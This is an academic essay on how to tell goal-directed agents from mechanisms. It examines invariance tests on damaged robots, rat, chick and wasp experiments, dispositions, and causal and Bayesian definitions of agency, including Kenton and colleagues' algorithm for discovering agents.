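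Zhang and colleagues are also too quick to say that their cells work without feedback. A Bubble cell repeatedly compares itself with its neighbors, so if a swap fails, the next comparison gives the same result and the cell tries again. The list even has something like a blueprint, since reversing the comparison in every cell makes it sort itself into descending order just as well. So with one pushable faulty cell, Bubble passes the invariance test and can take on a new target. Anyone who thinks this is sufficient for agency has to count the list as an agent.

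### Does it matter whether the system represents the change?

Bongard's robot stores an estimate of its shortened leg, Cully's robot stores only how well its gaits now work, and Kano's robot and the sorting list store nothing about the damage. If they all reach their targets, the difference in what they store may not matter for agency.

An agent may not need to represent changes in its body or surroundings, since animals may not always do so either. A person can adjust their stride on a sloping pavement without noticing the slope. According to Weiss, Lipson suggested that cognitive scientists might use the self-modeling robot to investigate whether people and other animals have abstract representations of their bodies. If a living brittle star turned out to lack a record of its injuries, it would be odd to deny that Kano's robot is an agent merely because the robot lacks one too.

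But robots that do equally well in one test may perform very differently in the next. Suppose each damaged robot had to turn on the spot. Bongard's robot could test turns on its corrected self-model before making any. Cully's robot would need a new map, because the old one predicts only walking speed. Kano's robot can change direction as soon as someone moves the joystick, but its rule works only for crawling.

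A different kind of damage would produce a different ranking. Suppose someone crosses two wires, so that one motor turns left when the program tells it to turn right. Cully's robot would treat this like any other loss of speed and search for a gait that still worked. Bongard's robot, after damage, could change only the lengths of its simulated legs, so it would try to explain the strange tilting that way and might settle on a false model of its body. A representation helps only with changes it can express, so a robot that just measures its own speed may cope with a fault that the robot with the self-model misdiagnoses.

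How a system maintains its target is therefore good evidence about which untried changes it would survive. This is useful because nobody can try every change. Some theorems even imply that an agent that adapts to enough changes must have learned how its actions cause their effects. An investigator can also test whether a stored representation guides a system's behavior. If someone replaced the self-model in Bongard's robot with one in which a different leg was short, and the robot then chose a gait suited to that leg, the self-model must have been guiding it. This test would not apply to Kano's robot, which has no self-model to replace.

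Still, a representation of damage is not the mark of an agent. James proposed that the idea of the end helps determine what an agent does, and an injury is not an end. Bongard's robot represented its short leg, but the researchers supplied the aim of moving forward, as a score for the program to maximize. A garage's diagnostic computer can likewise list every fault in a car without having a goal.

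## Animals whose actions are given new effects

Few people doubt that rats, chicks and human beings are agents, so when one of them fails an invariance test, the failure is at least as much evidence against the test as against the animal's agency. For more than a century, experimenters have injured animals' brains, rotated their eyes and changed the effects of their movements. The animals have coped with some of these changes but not others.

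### Rats with a new gait

Lashley and McCarthy (1926), in *The Survival of the Maze Habit After Cerebellar Injuries*, taught seven rats a maze with eight dead ends. Each rat ran five times a day until it had made ten runs in a row without an error. After ten days without practice, six of the rats ran the maze again until they met the same standard. The experimenters then burned away much of each rat's cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, and retested the rats ten or more days later.

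| Rat | Errors while learning | Errors in retest before injury | Errors in retest after injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | not tested | 15 |
| 2 | 81 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 60 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 43 | 52 | 97 |
| 6 (blinded) | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 (blinded) | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Rats 6 and 7 lost their eyes after learning the maze, and were already blind at the first retest shown here. Lashley and McCarthy leave out rat 5, which had an infection, and report that the average rose from 3.8 errors before the injury to 6.3 after it. But the second average includes rat 1, which was not retested before the injury. For the five rats with both scores, the average rose only from 3.8 to 4.6.

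Rat 4 is the most informative. Thirty days after the operation it still dragged itself along in lunges, as if pulling a heavy weight. Its retest took 801 seconds, compared with 229 before the injury, but it made no errors. If it had learned the maze as a fixed series of muscle contractions, its new gait would have carried it into the dead ends. It must have learned something about the route that it could still use when its movements changed.

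Rat 5 lost the maze habit but learned it again, and at autopsy the experimenters found no trace of a cerebellum. They concluded that the cerebellum plays no significant part in maze running. However, Lalonde and Strazielle (2003), in *The effects of cerebellar damage on maze learning in animals*, report that it contributes to working memory and to procedural maze learning. This bears on the question of where the brain stores the habit, but doesn't change the finding that rat 4 kept to its route with a new gait.

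In 1930 D. A. Macfarlane changed rats' movements without injuring them. Some rats learned a flooded maze by swimming, and he then put in a floor so that they had to wade. Others learned by wading and then had to swim. The limbs move quite differently in swimming and wading, but the rats kept to the correct route with little trouble.

Rats did much worse when experimenters changed the maze instead. *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze* (Curtis, 1936) reviews several such experiments. In 1908 Harvey Carr and John B. Watson built a maze of long parallel alleys with a removable middle section. When they removed this section, the turns came in the same order and the food was nearer, but the rats ran too far along each alley and hit the end walls. Stella Vincent trained rats in a maze with hinged side walls, and when she folded the walls down, the rats had to learn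 the maze again as if it were new. Rotating a maze also confused them. Carr got some rats used to a maze in four positions a quarter-turn apart, and they were lost again when he turned it by an eighth.

After all of these changes, the old sequence of turns still led to the food. The rats' performance was remarkably invariant when they had to use new gaits but seemed mechanical when the alleys were shortened, so an investigator who tried only one of these changes would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one it was.

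### Eyes turned upside down

In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of newts and frogs by 180 degrees, which swapped up with down and front with back. When a lure appeared above such an animal, it struck downwards, and it went on striking in the wrong direction for months although it kept missing. Sperry also cut the optic nerve in some animals and let it regrow. The fibers returned to their old places in the brain, so an animal with a rotated eye recovered its sight but still struck in the wrong direction. The nerve had regrown in its usual pattern, much as the isolated limpet cell went through its usual divisions even though it was not part of a body.

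Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, objected that such experiments altered the animal's body and concerned reflexes, so he altered the animal's surroundings instead. He trained 40 chicks to eat from a cup, then put each hungry chick alone in a straight runway with the cup in view. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For half the chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick did, and for the others it moved twice as far.

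If a chick takes a step of length s towards the cup, and the cup moves m times as far, the gap between them changes by

(m − 1)s

With m = 1/2, a 10-centimeter step toward the cup closes the gap by 5 centimeters. With m = 2, the same step widens the gap by 10 centimeters, so the chick can reach the cup only by walking away from it. Raising m from 0 to 1/2 is like weakening a thermostat's heater, while raising it to 2 is like reversing the heater's effect.

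Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute for each. It started 7.6 centimeters from the cup, and started further away only after four successes in a row. For half the chicks in each group, the whole visible surroundings moved with the cup. The table gives the share of trials in which the chicks reached the food.

| What moved | Half as far as the chick | Twice as far as the chick |
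|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| Everything in view | 94% | 22% |

On the last day Hershberger switched off the motor, and every group reached the cup in at least 96 percent of trials. The chicks that had failed were therefore hungry enough, able to walk and able to recognize the cup. The control chicks had reached a moving cup, so the failures were due to the reversal rather than to the cup's movement alone.

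Even so, some chicks found ways around it. A piece of glittering tape marked the spot where chick and cup would meet. When only the cup moved, nearly all the chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn and eat. Then they began turning towards the cup too early, so they chased it up the runway again and succeeded less often. In the other group, chick number 3 stepped sideways with its head up, facing the wall, until the tape over the cup was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup away like the others.

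Chick 3 therefore passed the test by re-planning, while its ordinary way of approaching food did not change. Hershberger interprets the ordinary approach as a control loop that makes a chosen object loom larger. On this view, the chick can choose what to approach but not the muscle movements that bring the object closer. He allows that a self-reorganizing system, like Ashby's homeostat, could eventually have corrected the reversal, but he saw no sign of this in the chicks.

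People can correct a reversal of this kind. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton covered one eye and wore a lens over the other that turned everything upside down and swapped left and right. His hand seemed to move left when he moved it right, so his first attempts to reach things went wrong. In his longer experiment he wore the lens for 87 hours over eight days, and by the end he could move around with little difficulty. When he took it off, he made wrong movements for a while, which suggests that he had changed how his eyes guided his movements instead of working out each one.

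Stratton also reported that things sometimes began to look upright. In 1999 David Linden and colleagues had four people wear inverting spectacles for several days. All four learned to act skillfully but still saw the world upside down. Whether people adapt completely thus depends on which target the investigator named, acting successfully or seeing an upright world.

Newts, chicks and people can't be fairly ranked in agency by how well they did, because the newts had a surgical injury, the chicks were days old with very little experience of walking, and Stratton knew what his lens did. A fairer comparison would have given adult animals of each kind the same reversal and the same time to practice.

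### Goal-directed actions and habits

A rat that runs to food along a learned route may not be running for the sake of the food. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if the animal performs it because the action causes a certain outcome and the animal currently values that outcome. They test this by changing the value of the outcome or its causal link to the action and seeing whether the animal acts differently.

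Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson carried out the value test in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to obtain one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. After each rat ate one of the two kinds, the experimenters injected it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Some rats came to dislike the pellet they had worked for, and others the free one. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that disliked the pellet they had worked for pressed less than the others.

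Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, because no pellets came. They seem to have combined two things they had learned at different times: that pressing produced this pellet, and that this pellet was now nasty.

The following year, Adams found that practice could remove the effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the pressing whether or not the rat still wants the pellet.

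The other test depends on how much an action changes the chance of its outcome:

ΔP = P(outcome if the animal acts) − P(outcome if it does not)

If a press has a 5 percent chance of producing a pellet and no pellets come otherwise, ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers pellets with a 5 percent chance in each comparable moment without a press, ΔP falls to zero. Food follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely.

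Bernard Balleine and Dickinson reported an experiment of this kind in 1998. Rats learned two actions that produced two different foods, and then also received one of the foods for free. They cut back more on the action that had earned that food than on the other. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the frontal cortex did not make this distinction. In a related experiment that year, Dickinson and colleagues made lever presses hold back food that would otherwise have arrived. Rats with a lot of practice kept pressing, while less practiced rats pressed less. Hershberger's runway also made an action hold back food, so by this standard the chicks' approach was not goal-directed, even though they had hardly had time to form a habit.

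These tests examine a different kind of constancy from the maze experiments. A goal-directed animal keeps its target and gives up behavior that no longer serves it, whereas an animal acting from habit continues the behavior even when the result loses its value or no longer depends on the behavior. Rat 4's lunging run is compatible with either explanation, because Lashley and McCarthy never made the food unattractive. A rat could follow a route out of habit and still adjust its steps to a damaged body.

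An animal that fails the value test isn't always acting out of habit. In 1992 Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then tested them when they were full. They pressed as much as before unless they had previously eaten that food on a full stomach. The inexperienced rats apparently hadn't learned that the food was less attractive when they were full. It is also unclear how much practice people need to form a habit. In five experiments that Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018, extra training did not make people less sensitive to the value of an outcome.

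### The digger wasp

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have often used the digger wasp *Sphex* as an example of an animal whose behavior looks intelligent until someone interferes with it. The wasp drags a paralyzed cricket to the mouth of its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away during the inspection. The wasp brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre did this forty times with the same wasp, and it repeated the inspection every time.

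In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced how this story lost half its content as one author after another retold it. Fabre had repeated the experiment in another colony, where the wasps gave up the inspection after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. Later naturalists also found wasps that changed their routine. Keijzer's correction shows that an invariance test on a few individuals can't support a claim about a whole species, but it doesn't show that wasps plan.

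The usual reading of the story has another weakness. In all forty trials the wasp compensated for Fabre's interference by retrieving its cricket and bringing it back to the burrow. It also inspected the burrow again each time, which seemed unnecessary to a human observer, but something could have crawled in while the wasp was fetching the cricket and the burrow was unguarded. Each inspection was a way to find out whether anything had changed inside, and was wasteful only if nothing had.

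### Markers of a goal

Animals often can't detect whether they have reached a goal in time to act on it. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mistakes in action* that goal-directed actions therefore start and stop in response to markers. A marker is something physical that indicates an object or event calling for action, or indicates that the action has gone far enough.

Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that begin a clot, detect injury indirectly. They respond to a repeated sequence of three amino acids in collagen, a protein that blood normally meets only when a vessel is damaged. The goal of eating is to nourish the body's tissues, but food takes hours to reach them, so an animal that ate until they were well supplied would eat far too much. Stretching of the stomach is one of several markers that end the meal sooner.

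Because the marker is not the goal, it can occur without the goal, either naturally or in an experiment. Platelets also encounter the amino acid sequence on the fatty deposits in diseased arteries, where they can form a clot that blocks the vessel. In experiments with dummy prey, toads approached rectangles that moved lengthwise, as a worm does. The worm *C. elegans* crawls towards some harmful bacteria because they smell like the bacteria it eats.

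Hill and colleagues say that beavers stop adding sticks to a dam once enough water has built up behind it. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that the sound of running water helps prompt them to build. When he played a recording of that sound to captive beavers, they piled material against the loudspeaker, although no water was escaping there. Conversely, people who want to lower a beaver pond run a pipe through the dam and place its intake well upstream, where the beavers are less likely to notice the flow.

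The result of the loudspeaker test depends on whether the investigator, who has to name the beavers' target beforehand, chooses "quiet" or "deep water". Beavers that muffle the speaker reach the first target but not the second, because muffling it does nothing to deepen the pond. The same problem arose with the thermostat that had a hot cup of tea against it.

Hill and colleagues answer that the goal is whatever the marker is supposed to indicate, and that responding to a false marker is a mistake. In 1984, Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy objected to Nagel that in an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells persistently and by many means, so he would have to call destroying the body its goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the immune system's goal is still to destroy infections, and that it has mistaken the body's molecules for markers of infection.

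This description, though natural, relies on knowing what counts as a mistake. The standard for that comes from what living things need to survive, such as food, safety and a closed wound, and not from the behavior under test. An observer who saw only one sick patient's immune system could not have discovered that standard.

Learning makes an animal's goal easier to identify. Hill and colleagues describe monkeys that learned to treat a light as a marker for fruit juice, and worms that learned to avoid the odor of harmful bacteria after contact with them. An animal that stops following a marker once it no longer leads to food is not pursuing the marker for its own sake. It may be relying on another marker, such as taste, which an experimenter could also make misleading. But the more unrelated signs an animal checks against one another, the fewer outcomes fit all its corrections, and the stronger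 the case that one of those outcomes is its goal. A beaver that ignored the loudspeaker when the pond was already full would therefore give better evidence of wanting deep water than one that buried every speaker it heard.

### The cat at the mousehole

The experiments so far have relied on animals sometimes reaching their goals. In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but its behavior would look the same if it were waiting for something else, so it is unclear what makes a mouse its goal.

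Theories such as Nagel's identify a goal by a system's plasticity and persistence in reaching it, so they have trouble with systems that fail to reach their goals. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls this the problem of failure. Sperry's frogs are a real example. If we identify their target by where they strike, it is a point on the opposite side from the lure.

Tugby objects to identifying a goal by an inner representation, because it is hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could have one. The more obvious solution is to say that a cat is after a mouse if it would have pursued and caught one had one appeared. An invariance test checks such a statement by experiment. Tugby argues that statements of this form fail as definitions of a goal, for reasons familiar from the philosophical debate about dispositions. A disposition is a tendency such as fragility, which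 a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. The obvious definition of fragility, that a fragile thing would break if struck, has three kinds of counterexample, and each has a counterpart for goals.

**Testing for a property can remove it.** C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if someone tested it. Likewise, if the cat's owner offered it salmon the moment the mouse appeared, the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Lowell Nissen described a similar case in 1981, before Martin published his, in which a person means to unlock a door but would give up if they saw how intimidating the lock looked.

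**Something blocks the result.** David Lewis tried to repair the definition by requiring the thing to keep the internal property responsible for its disposition. But a pile of uranium can keep its disposition to undergo a chain reaction while boron rods absorb the radiation and prevent one. Similarly, a bird of prey may keep its aim and skill while strange shadows make it miss.

The result expected from a disposition or goal can occur without it. Lewis described a foam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because it makes an annoying noise that leads a man nearby to tear it apart. Similarly, Scheffler's cat would pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it isn't crouching there for cream.

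Tugby objects to adding "provided that nothing interferes" to the definition, because nobody could list everything that might interfere. If "interference" means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition requires only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. That is true of every cat and mouse, and equally of the ball and any spot on the table.

All three difficulties can arise in a laboratory. A changed maze may frighten a rat so much that it stops looking for food. The looking-glass runway blocks a chick that is plainly trying to eat. If an experimenter always puts the food on the left, a rat that turns left for no reason will appear to be seeking it. Experimenters deal with these problems by adding controls, which rule out particular explanations without requiring a list of every possible interference. Hershberger tested some chicks with a slower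 cup and kept the cup still on the final day. Adams and Dickinson included rats that became just as ill, but after eating the other pellet.

The value test can help with the case of the empty mousehole. Suppose someone makes the cat averse to mice, away from the hole, and it then stops waiting at the hole. If making it averse to cream instead doesn't change its waiting, we have good evidence that it was waiting for mice, even though no mouse appeared. Adams and Dickinson's own test worked this way, since no press produced food during it. The method can't identify a goal when the waiting is a habit, but then it is doubtful that the cat is waiting for anything.

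None of this refutes Tugby, because he is attacking a definition, not a method of gathering evidence. He suggests that goal-directedness may instead be a real property, a "power" that explains why a system would persist and that the system has whether or not it succeeds. Statements about what the system would do then describe symptoms of the property. If so, we should treat passing the invariance test as a doctor treats a fever, which is good evidence of infection although some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. But calling the property a power doesn't tell us which goal the cat has. Tugby also acknowledges that most or all powers may count as goal-directed if a little plasticity and persistence is enough, and that impossible goals may be a problem for the view.

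### Agency relative to a range of changes

A defender of the invariance criterion can reply that it was never meant to cover all changes. Definitions of persistence already cover only disturbances "within a certain range". In the debate about dispositions, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman similarly proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. On this view, a single plate of salmon doesn't matter if the cat would catch the mouse in enough cases.

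This reply is right that single failures prove little, and it describes the experiments well. The rats were robust to a new gait but not to shorter alleys, and the chicks were robust to a slower cup but not to a faster one. But the proportion of successes depends on which cases one counts. By the runway formula, walking towards the cup closes the gap whenever m is below 1. If an investigator picks m evenly between 0 and 1, simple approach always works in principle. If the range is 0 to 2, it works half the time, and if the range is 0 to 10, only a tenth of the time. The chick behaves the same way in all three ranges, so its score reflects the investigator's choice of range as much as the chick's behavior.

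Choosing the range after the results would make the criterion empty, since any system would pass if only its successes counted. One could instead use the conditions in which the species normally lives. A chick would do well in these, since its food rarely moves away at twice the chick's speed. But this brings in the animal's evolutionary history, which Nagel's kind of theory was meant to do without. It also excludes the unfamiliar obstacles that best distinguish a flexible animal from one with only ready-made responses.

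Specifying a range of changes also doesn't identify the animal's goal. A cat that would catch mice in nine cases out of ten might catch birds or find cream just as reliably, and widening the range only adds to the list of things it would pursue. The value test works better because it changes what the cat wants rather than the obstacles it faces. A usable claim about an animal must therefore name the outcome, the changes it was tested against and the evidence that the animal was acting for that outcome. For example, less practiced rats press a lever for a particular pellet and press less when that pellet makes them ill, which is unlike anything a ball in a bowl does. The broader claim that rats are agents because they reach the food whatever happens is false.

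## A mouse on ice and the causal definition of an agent

Some rats pressed a lever less once pressing it withheld food. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition based on this kind of response: an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions based on what it observes.

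Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can set off to the left or to the right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. At first, p is 0.75 and q is 0.9.

A mouse that sets off to the right can get the cheese in two ways. It can keep its footing when the cheese is on the right, or slip when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is therefore

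pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If the mouse sets off to the left, its chance of getting the cheese is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose, with p = 0.25, setting off to the right succeeds with probability 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30, and setting off to the left with probability 0.70. The best choice is now left, although the mouse still wants the cheese and the cheese is usually in the same place as before.

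| Ice and cheese | Chance if it sets off right | Chance if it sets off left |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| p = 0.6, q = 0.9 | 58% | 42% |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

The difference between the two chances is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is the ΔP of the lever experiments. The mouse should go right when it is positive. The last two rows show that not every change is informative. Slightly worse ice does not change the best choice, and neither does reversing the ice and moving the cheese at the same time. A mouse that kept going right in those cases might be adapting perfectly or not at all.

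The second row is a fair invariance test, because a mouse that kept its old policy would see its chance of reaching the cheese drop from 70 percent to 30. But an investigator who applies the causal definition looks for a change in the policy. The target stays the same, and the mouse changes its policy to keep its chance of reaching that target at 70 percent. A policy that never changed would count against agency here, however reliably it had led to the cheese so far.

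### Rules that respond to other rules

Kenton and colleagues express this with causal diagrams. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second with everything else held fixed. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also follows a rule. The choice follows the mouse's policy, the position follows p, and whether the mouse gets the cheese follows q. Ordinary diagrams leave these rules out, but Kenton and colleagues add them as "mechanism variables" and draw arrows between them too. Changing p or q can change the mouse's policy, so each has an arrow to the policy.

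The choice, position and cheese belong to the state, and the three rules belong to the mechanism. On this account, an agent is present where one part of the mechanism responds to other parts. The arrows also run against the order of events, since the rule for the mouse's position influences the rule for its choice, even though the mouse chooses before it reaches its position. This is possible because the mouse can learn about the ice on earlier runs.

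Researchers who infer causes from data often assume that no such arrows exist. The physical law that relates altitude to temperature, for instance, is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. The assumption fails for a firm that sets prices to maximize profit, because its pricing rule changes when customers become more sensitive to price.

### What the mouse can find out

The mouse can adapt only to changes it has some way of learning about. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the squares repeatedly, so that it can adjust its policy to what happened in earlier rounds. If a change to the ice applies in every round, it is a change to a mechanism variable, and the mouse can learn how the ice now behaves. If someone pushes the mouse to the left in a single late round, the push changes only its position in that round, and the mouse has had no chance to prepare. A mouse that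 misses the cheese because of an unannounced push still counts as an agent under the definition.

The awareness condition is reasonable, but it can also be used to excuse any failure. Most of Hershberger's chicks kept walking towards a cup that moved away twice as fast, despite having a hundred trials to learn what their steps did. A defender could say that they never became aware of the reversal, but a critic could reply that they had all the information they needed and failed to use it.

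Separate evidence of awareness would help settle such disputes. Suppose that after some rounds on the reversed ice, the mouse still set off to the right but turned its head to the left before it slipped. That would suggest it had learned what the ice does without changing its policy. The problem is smaller with people, since an experimenter can tell them what has changed.

### Picking out the decision and the goal

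The definition would be of little use if an investigator had to know the goal in advance. Kenton and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that finds decisions and goals by experiment. First, the experimenter takes each pair of variables in turn, holds all the others fixed, varies one and sees whether the other responds. This produces the arrows, including those between mechanisms. Each arrow from one mechanism to another then has to meet two further conditions:

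1. The response continues when the experimenter stops the first variable from affecting anything else. If so, the system cares about that variable for its own sake.
2. The response stops when the experimenter removes all the effects of the second variable. If so, the second variable was adapting for the sake of its effects.

If an arrow meets both conditions, the algorithm labels the first variable a utility (a measure of how well things turn out for the agent) and the second a decision.

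In the mouse's case, getting the cheese affects nothing else in the diagram, so the arrow from q to the policy meets the first condition. To check the second, someone could carry the mouse to a side chosen by a coin toss, regardless of which way it sets off. The mouse then has no reason to care where the cheese usually is, so its policy stops responding to q. Getting the cheese is therefore a utility, and the choice of direction is a decision.

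The arrow from p fails the first condition because the mouse's position is only a means to the cheese. If someone hands out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about slipping.

The second condition also distinguishes adapting to a change from being affected by one. Suppose the more slippery ice is colder, and cold feet make a mouse veer left. Its policy changes with p, and by luck the change improves its chances. But the mouse would still veer left if a coin toss decided where it ended up. Similarly, the side of a bowl pushes a ball just as hard after someone has glued the ball in place.

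Kenton and colleagues apply the method to the worry that systems that recommend content might shift people's opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of each user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The usual diagram suggests that this system has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if the designers fitted the model to past clicks, those clicks already reflect how recommendations had swayed people. If people became easier to sway, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues take this response as a sign that the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way. The usual diagram is the same whether or not the model was fitted to past clicks, so only the arrows between mechanisms show the difference.

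### What the algorithm assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm identifies the agents, decisions and utilities correctly under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision that can affect one of its utilities, and no two agents share a utility or are otherwise linked in a way that would merge them.
- After every change, each agent adopts the best policy available, given what the other agents do.
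- An agent that is indifferent between policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only decisions respond to other mechanisms in the way that the two conditions describe.
- The experimenter can replace the rule for any variable with any other definite rule.

The first assumption fails when a robot has the same goal as the person it helps, and the algorithm then treats them as one agent. The second assumption is unrealistic for mice, but an imperfect mouse can still reveal an arrow if its policy responds at all.

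The fourth assumption, that nothing except an agent's decision adapts for the sake of its effects, matters most for the philosophical question. Because of it, the proof shows that the experiments will identify the agents if agents' decisions, and nothing else, adapt in this way, but it can't show that such adaptation is sufficient for agency.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects to the causal definition's need for mechanism variables, its assumption that some variables represent utilities, and its yes-or-no verdict. It proposes a continuous measure instead, based on how useful the supposed goal is for predicting the system's behavior. A continuous measure suits a clumsy mouse that switches direction in only some of the cases where it should.

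### The rock, the thermostat and the trained program

Kenton and colleagues contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. No agent trying to stop the water could have done better. But the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it blocks the pipe only by accident.

They also consider a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt to this, so they conclude that it isn't an agent. A thermostat with integral control raises its signal when someone opens a window, which might be called adapting, but it still uses the same rule to turn readings into signals. Its signal would also respond to the window if the heater were stuck at a steady output, when no signal could affect the room.

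The third case is a program that has learned a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts the program to obtain more reward. Developers often freeze the policy after training. If its actions then start to have different effects, a frozen policy will generally behave as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But training in the altered environment would have produced a different policy, so they do count the training process as an agent.

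In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) adopt the causal definition but treat agency as a matter of degree, depending on how a system chooses actions, represents their outcomes and adapts. They exclude the thermostat but note that a language model can adjust its responses to the conversation so far without changing its internal parameters. This counts as a change of policy if the policy is the rule for answering the latest message, which varies with what came before, but not if it is the rule that takes in the whole conversation, which is fixed.

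The question about Ashby's homeostat also applies to the mouse, because the mouse may have one fixed way of learning that produces different choices on different ice.

### Does the maker count?

If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

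One objection is that almost any artifact then counts as part of an agent. A carpenter would have made a longer coat peg for thicker coats, so the peg and the carpenter together form an agent. If a plumber had chosen the rock to fit the pipe, it would also be part of an agent, but an identical rock that had rolled in would not.

An example in *Discovering Agents* itself shows how easily this can happen. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If the diagram includes all three variables, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the reading a utility. If a second modeler leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If a third modeler leaves out the readings instead, the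 algorithm labels the thermometer the utility. Kenton and colleagues accept all three results and conclude that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeler includes.

They can answer the objection by saying that the label applies to how the thermometer came to be made, which somebody did decide. The algorithm has detected an agent in the thermometer's past, so no one has to call the thermometer on the wall an agent. But the same answer applies to the thermostat. The ability to adapt belongs to its designers, and adding them to the system doesn't make the device any more of an agent than the peg.

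The answer also confuses what someone would have built with what will happen now. If someone rewires the heater tonight, the room will be cold tomorrow, even if the designers would have planned for the rewiring had they known about it. But if a technician comes and replaces the controls whenever the room is cold, the thermostat and technician together do keep the room warm. A creation process should therefore count as part of an agent only while it can still act on the system. A program that its developers retrain every week is then part of a larger agent that can adapt, but a copy running unattended on someone's computer must pass the test by itself.

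Even when a causal diagram includes the training process, the number of agents can depend on how detailed the diagram is. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each action, and an actor uses these estimates to pick one. If the effects of actions change, the critic's estimates change, and the actor changes only because the critic has. The algorithm for finding agents identifies two, and the usual analysis suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the environment, although together they clearly steer it. A coarser diagram without the critic shows one agent that does have this incentive. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that the coarser diagram is a valid abstraction of the finer one, and that its single agent has the reward as its utility.

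### Judging by what a system actually does

An older approach requires no experiments. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system's behavior. One treats the system as a device, with a rule that maps inputs to outputs. The other treats it as an agent that mostly takes the best actions for some goal. If D and G are the probabilities that the two descriptions give to the observed behavior, and the observer considers them equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

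probability that it is an agent = G/(G + D)

A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a desire to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

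Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it, while described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
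|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favors the agent description by about 940 to 1. The long path also favors it, because the balloon was hard to reach even by a poor route. But the method depends on which goals the observer allows. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. When the observer assumed one fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5. When the observer allowed the goal to change, the agent description scored 30.3, better than the device description.

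Kenton and colleagues make two objections. First, a system with very few possible behaviors leaves nothing to compress. "It goes right" describes a mouse that always goes right as well as "it wants the cheese" does. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count an accidental success like the rock's as agency. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because "it stays where it is" is about as simple as a description of a rock can be.

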